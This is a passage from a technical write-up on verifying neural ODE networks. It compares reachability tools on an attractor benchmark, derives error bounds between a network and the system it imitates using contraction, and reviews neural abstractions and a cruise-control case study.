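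Sayed and colleagues also compared single calculations on the attractor, without splitting. They measured size as the side of a five-dimensional cube with the same volume as the computed set:

| Tool | Run time (s) | Size |
|---|---|---|
| TNODEV | 0.32 | 0.030 |
| NNV 2.0 | 2.16 | 0.040 |
| CORA | 12.34 | 0.022 |

By this measure, the initial box has size 0.020. The true set should shrink to about 0.012, judging by how fast the 2015 network contracts volumes along the central trajectory. All three computed sets are therefore noticeably loose, although no axis-aligned box could fit a tilted set exactly. The comparison also slightly favours CORA, because Sayed and colleagues used the volume of CORA's zonotope itself but used the volume of a box around NNV's set.

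TNODEV's time of 0.32 seconds may not include all of its computation. The proof with nine sub-boxes took 17 reachability calculations, averaging about 3.2 seconds each, ten times the figure in the table. The initial search for violations and other overheads could account for part of the difference, but so could the time CORA takes to compute the rough flowpipe needed for the first step.

As in the earlier runs, the hidden neurons start far from the values that match the outputs. These starting states happen to suit axis-aligned boxes, because the third hidden neuron soon becomes so large that tanh is almost flat, which weakens its effect on the others.

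On a correct trajectory near the origin, tanh is steep for all three hidden neurons. A small five-dimensional box would widen exponentially there at about 2.0 per second, or tenfold every 1.15 seconds, even though the true spread levels off. The box would shrink with the two-equation version of the network. Rewriting the network in that form first would therefore probably help TIRA at least as much as splitting the initial set.

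### The pendulum benchmark

Nobody appears to have published a successful verification of the pendulum benchmark. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues left it out of their comparison, and Sayed and colleagues left it out of both of theirs. One likely reason is that these papers define a neural ODE as a system without outside input, such as the pendulum's torque, so a user would have to add a clock variable or treat the torque as an unknown within fixed limits.

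The pendulum would be a harder test for box methods because it swings. Based on its weights, a small box near rest would widen about tenfold every 0.8 seconds under mixed monotonicity, while the true set slowly contracts. Zonotopes and Taylor models can rotate with the set and should do much better.

There is some evidence that JuliaReach and NNVODE could handle the pendulum network. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also tested a cart that balances a pole, controlled by a CTRNN with eight neurons, for twelve equations in all. With an initial uncertainty of 10⁻⁴ and a horizon of 2 seconds, JuliaReach took 35.5 seconds and NNVODE took 834.7. The pendulum network has only five equations, or six with a clock, so its size alone should not be an obstacle.

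### Limits on any general method

These successes don't mean that a tool could handle every small continuous network. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that a ReLU network four neurons wide can simulate any computer program if it is repeatedly applied to its own output. Deciding whether such a network ever reaches a given region can then amount to deciding whether a program halts, which no algorithm can do in general.

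They extend this to neural ODEs with five variables, discretized into steps of length 1. The vector field must be piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of linear pieces with constant offsets, and it may change over time. For such systems, deciding whether a trajectory enters a region within T steps is NP-complete if T is written as T tally marks. If T is written in ordinary digits, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no method can solve every case in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

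The attractor also has five variables, but it uses tanh, its vector field doesn't change over time, and the benchmark concerns the continuous flow. Bournez and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to tanh and whether a continuous flow of this piecewise-affine kind can simulate a computer exactly. They do show that verification with a small tolerance is NP-complete for discrete tanh networks six neurons wide.

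Bournez and colleagues suggest that verifiers slow down over long integration times because the problem is intrinsically hard, and that better solvers would not remove the difficulty. This may be true of the worst cases, but it does not reliably predict how running time will grow for a particular network. On the attractor, NNVODE took only 0.9 seconds longer to run for an integration time of 10 seconds than for one of 2.5 seconds.

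## From a proof about the network to the system it imitates

TNODEV's safety proof holds for the attractor network but not for the attractor it imitates. The network's first output starts within 0.01 of zero, and the proof shows that it ends between −1.29 and −1.23. The attractor only moves towards the origin, so its first coordinate would stay within 0.01 of zero. The two differ so much because the network's hidden neurons in that run start far from the values that match the outputs.

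When started correctly, the network follows the attractor closely, but a flowpipe still bounds only the network's behavior. To prove that the system is safe, we need a number g such that the network's outputs and the system's state, starting from the same point, never get further apart than g within the time horizon. Expanding the flowpipe's outputs by g in every direction then gives a set that contains every state the system can reach. If this set doesn't overlap the unsafe set, the system is safe too.

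### The exponential bound

Trischler and D'Eleuterio take a value for g from Funahashi and Nakamura's theorem. If τ is large enough,

g = (2E/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

Here E is the largest error in the vector field, measured as the distance between the velocity the feed-forward network computes and the true velocity, anywhere in the region of interest. L is the system's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the difference in velocity between two states to the distance between those states. T is the time horizon.

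For the attractor, L is 0.3, the faster of its two decay rates. The velocity from the 2015 weights is off by about 0.007 at the point (1, 0), so E is at least that. Over the 20 seconds that Musau and Johnson simulated, g is at least 19. Their square of starting points has sides of length 2, so a bound this large is useless. Over the 40 seconds that Trischler and D'Eleuterio simulated, the bound is almost 8,000.

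Trischler and D'Eleuterio acknowledge that their networks do much better in practice than this bound. The formula allows neighbouring trajectories to separate at the maximum rate set by L, which measures the size of the differences in velocity but not their direction. In the attractor, those differences bring trajectories together.

The maximum that Trischler and D'Eleuterio printed for E, 8.9 × 10⁻⁵, is almost certainly the squared error. At the corner (1, −1), the weights give an error of about 0.0094, and its square matches the printed figure. Putting the printed value into the formula gives a g of 0.24 for 20 seconds, when it should be about 25.

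### A bound that uses the attraction

We can do much better by using the attractor's own equations. Let (a, b) be the network's outputs minus the attractor's state. The network moves at the attractor's velocity plus an error (d₁, d₂) of length at most E, so

da/dt = −0.2a + d₁ and db/dt = −0.3b + d₂

The distance r between the two trajectories therefore obeys dr/dt ≤ −0.2r + E. Once r reaches E/0.2, the pull towards zero is at least as strong as the error, so r can't grow any further. If the trajectories start at the same point, r never exceeds E/0.2, however long they run. With E = 0.0094, this gives g = 0.047.

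The argument requires the network's outputs to stay in the square, where E applies. They do, because the attractor moves inwards at 0.2 or more on each side of the square, and an error of 0.0094 is far too small to reverse that. The leak term adds a further error of less than 0.0004 at any time.

| Over 20 seconds | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| Exponential bound, E = 0.0094 | 25 |
| Bound from attraction, E = 0.0094 | 0.047 |
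| Musau and Johnson's 100 simulations | 0.00957 |

The new bound is still about five times the simulated gap because it assumes that the worst error acts all the time and in the worst direction. The error actually falls quickly as the outputs approach the origin, and is already down to about 0.002 at (0.5, −0.5).

Control theorists call a system like the attractor "contracting". *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) defines a system as contracting at rate c if, for any two states, the dot product of their difference in velocity and their difference in state is at most −c times the squared distance between them. For the attractor, that product is −0.2a² − 0.3b², so c is 0.2. *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (2022) gives the general form of the bound. Once the effect of any difference in starting states has died out, a disturbance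 of size at most D can keep a contracting system at most χD/c from its undisturbed path. The factor χ depends on how one measures distance, and is 1 for ordinary distance.

The pendulum's swings also die out, so a bound of this kind might work near rest, with a larger χ, but the pendulum benchmark has no E. The attractor network contains an explicit copy of its target's vector field, which we can compare with the original point by point. The pendulum has two states, its angle and its speed, while its network has five, and training matched only the first of those five to anything physical. To compare the vector fields, we would first need to know which network state corresponds to each pendulum state, and training doesn't establish that. All the evidence for the pendulum network therefore comes from simulations, such as Musau and Johnson's four-second comparison.

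### Certifying the error

The bound of 0.047 is not yet proven either. It relies on the value 0.0094, which comes from evaluating the error in the vector field at particular points, and the error could be larger between them. The 100 simulations have the same weakness, because they cover only some of the possible trajectories.

Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, show that a low average error on samples can hide larger errors. They trained a network to predict 50 steps of a simple nonlinear system, and its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, a root mean squared error of about 0.045. When they searched the whole input region for predictions that were off by more than 0.1, they found 29 counterexamples and could certify the network on 99.03% of the region.

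For a network as small as the attractor's, a grid is enough to bound E, the maximum error. The sizes of A and B limit the change in the error to about 4.8 per unit of distance. On an even grid of 250,000 points, no point in the square is more than 0.0029 from a grid point, so E can exceed the largest error on the grid by at most 0.014. If that largest error is 0.0094, then E is below 0.024 and g is below 0.12. With 25 million points, the bound on g falls to about 0.054. A strict proof would also have to account for rounding. The number of grid points needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, so this method soon becomes impractical for larger networks.

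Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, use a solver instead. They start with known equations that are hard to verify and train a ReLU network N to approximate their vector field F. The solver, dReal, then searches the whole region for a state x at which F(x) and N(x) differ by more than a chosen tolerance ε. If it finds one, they add that state and others near it to the training data and train again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, ε is a certified bound on the error.

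They then verify the network with the error built in:

dx/dt = N(x) + d, where d can be any vector of size at most ε and can change at every moment

Every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of this disturbed network. To see why, let d be the difference between the true velocity and N(x) along any trajectory of the original system. The solver has shown that d is never larger than ε, so d is a disturbance the model allows. Therefore, if the disturbed network is safe, so is the original system. The converse doesn't hold, because the disturbed network is an over-approximation.

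This method needs no separate g, because the reachability tool computes how far the errors can push the state. If the system contracts, the flowpipe can reflect that. The method also suits the attractor, whose A tanh(By + θ) is a feed-forward network. The proof doesn't depend on the ReLU, so with a certified E this network would already be a neural abstraction of the attractor. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) extends the method to sigmoid networks, which can be checked with Flow\*.

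Abate and colleagues proved six small systems safe in this way, taking 19 to 308 seconds for each. Flow\*, working directly on the original equations, was much faster on two of them (1.3 seconds against 215 for a jet engine model) but failed on the other four. Flow\* relies on derivatives, and some of those four have vector fields with infinitely steep slopes at certain points. The solver was the main bottleneck in Abate and colleagues' method. Mathiesen and colleagues replaced it with a method that splits the region into boxes, approximates the system in each box by a linear function with a bounded error, and compares the network with that approximation. They certified ten larger networks, including one for a spacecraft model with seven variables, in under 95 seconds each. dReal reached the one-hour time limit on eight of the ten.

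Engineers can treat a controller's error in the same way. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces a slow but provably safe controller with a neural network. The original controller is designed to tolerate a disturbance of a certain size, so its guarantees also hold for any network whose error provably stays within the corresponding limit.

All these methods compare a network with equations or another explicit description of a system. That is enough for the attractor, which is only a pair of equations. A real pendulum has friction and play in its bearing that the textbook equation leaves out, and a solver can't find these omissions by searching the equation.

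### The bound between neural ODEs and residual networks

A continuous network also differs from its discrete counterpart. A block of a residual network adds a layer's output to its input, turning u into u + f(u). One Euler step of length 1 from u gives the same result for the neural ODE dx/dt = f(x). *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) bounds the difference between this result and the ODE's solution at time 1.

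They use Taylor's theorem. For each neuron, the difference equals that neuron's entry in ½f′(x)f(x), where f′ is the Jacobian and x is the neural ODE's state at some unknown moment between times 0 and 1. Since the moment is unknown, they compute a flowpipe for the whole interval and bound the expression over all of it, which gives a box of possible errors. To verify the neural ODE, they can compute the residual network's outputs, add the box, and check whether the enlarged set is safe. To verify the residual network instead, they add the negative of the box to the neural ODE's reachable set.

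Their example is the attractor network with the 2015 matrices. Each neuron's starting value can vary by about 10% around a correct start, with outputs of (0.5, 0.8). The new bound limits the error in this box to 0.064, while an earlier formula, which contains the exponential of a Lipschitz constant of 3.62, gives 0.64. With the new bound, they proved in both directions of the method that at time 1 the first output lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and the second between 0.3 and 0.85. The proof failed with the earlier bound because the enlarged sets extended outside the safe region.

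The method saves less work than it appears to. Sayed and colleagues present it as a way to verify one model without running verification tools on the other, but its first step computes a flowpipe for the neural ODE. That flowpipe already contains all the states at time 1, so one could check those directly. The bound is more useful, because it covers the Euler error that otherwise prevents a proof about a discrete network from applying to a continuous one.

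It doesn't bring either network closer to the attractor. For that, we still need g, which is about 0.0085 over one second if E is 0.0094. In this example, the attractor satisfies the same property. Starting from any allowed output, its exact solution at time 1 has a first coordinate between 0.36 and 0.46 and a second between 0.53 and 0.66, well inside the safe region.

### The cruise-control study

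Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared learned models with an original in their 2022 paper. In their case study, a neural network controls a car that must keep a safe distance from the car ahead. They verified the same controller with three models of the cars: the equations from an existing benchmark and two neural ODEs trained on simulation data. The learned models keep the standard relations between position, velocity and acceleration, and use a neural network only for the rate at which the two cars' accelerations change.

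| Model of the cars | Run time (s) | Size of reachable set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original equations | 14.9 | Smallest | Safe |
| Learned, linear | 0.86 | Largest | Safe |
| Learned, nonlinear | 998.7 | In between | Safe |

The three reachable sets were largely similar. This is some evidence that training went well, since a badly wrong model would probably have produced a visibly different set. Learning a model doesn't necessarily make verification easier. Verification was 17 times as fast for the linear model as for the original, but it took 67 times as long for the nonlinear one.

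However, these are three separate proofs about three models, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give no bound on the difference between them. Similar sets don't imply similar trajectories, because two models can cover the same range of distances while disagreeing about which start leads to which distance. The right verdict doesn't require an accurate model either, because if the cars stay well clear of the unsafe distance, a fairly inaccurate model will be safe too. The sizes of the sets are also hard to interpret, since a larger set may come from a real difference in behaviour or just from a looser over-approximation.

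In this study the agreement matters little for safety, because the original equations were available and had their own proof. It would matter if an engineer had only the learned model, but then there would be no original to compare it with. With a certified bound on the error in the learned accelerations, the engineer could add that error to the linear model as a disturbance. If the enlarged set still kept a safe distance, the proof would also hold for the original equations. The 0.86-second run doesn't include that disturbance or the work of certifying the bound.
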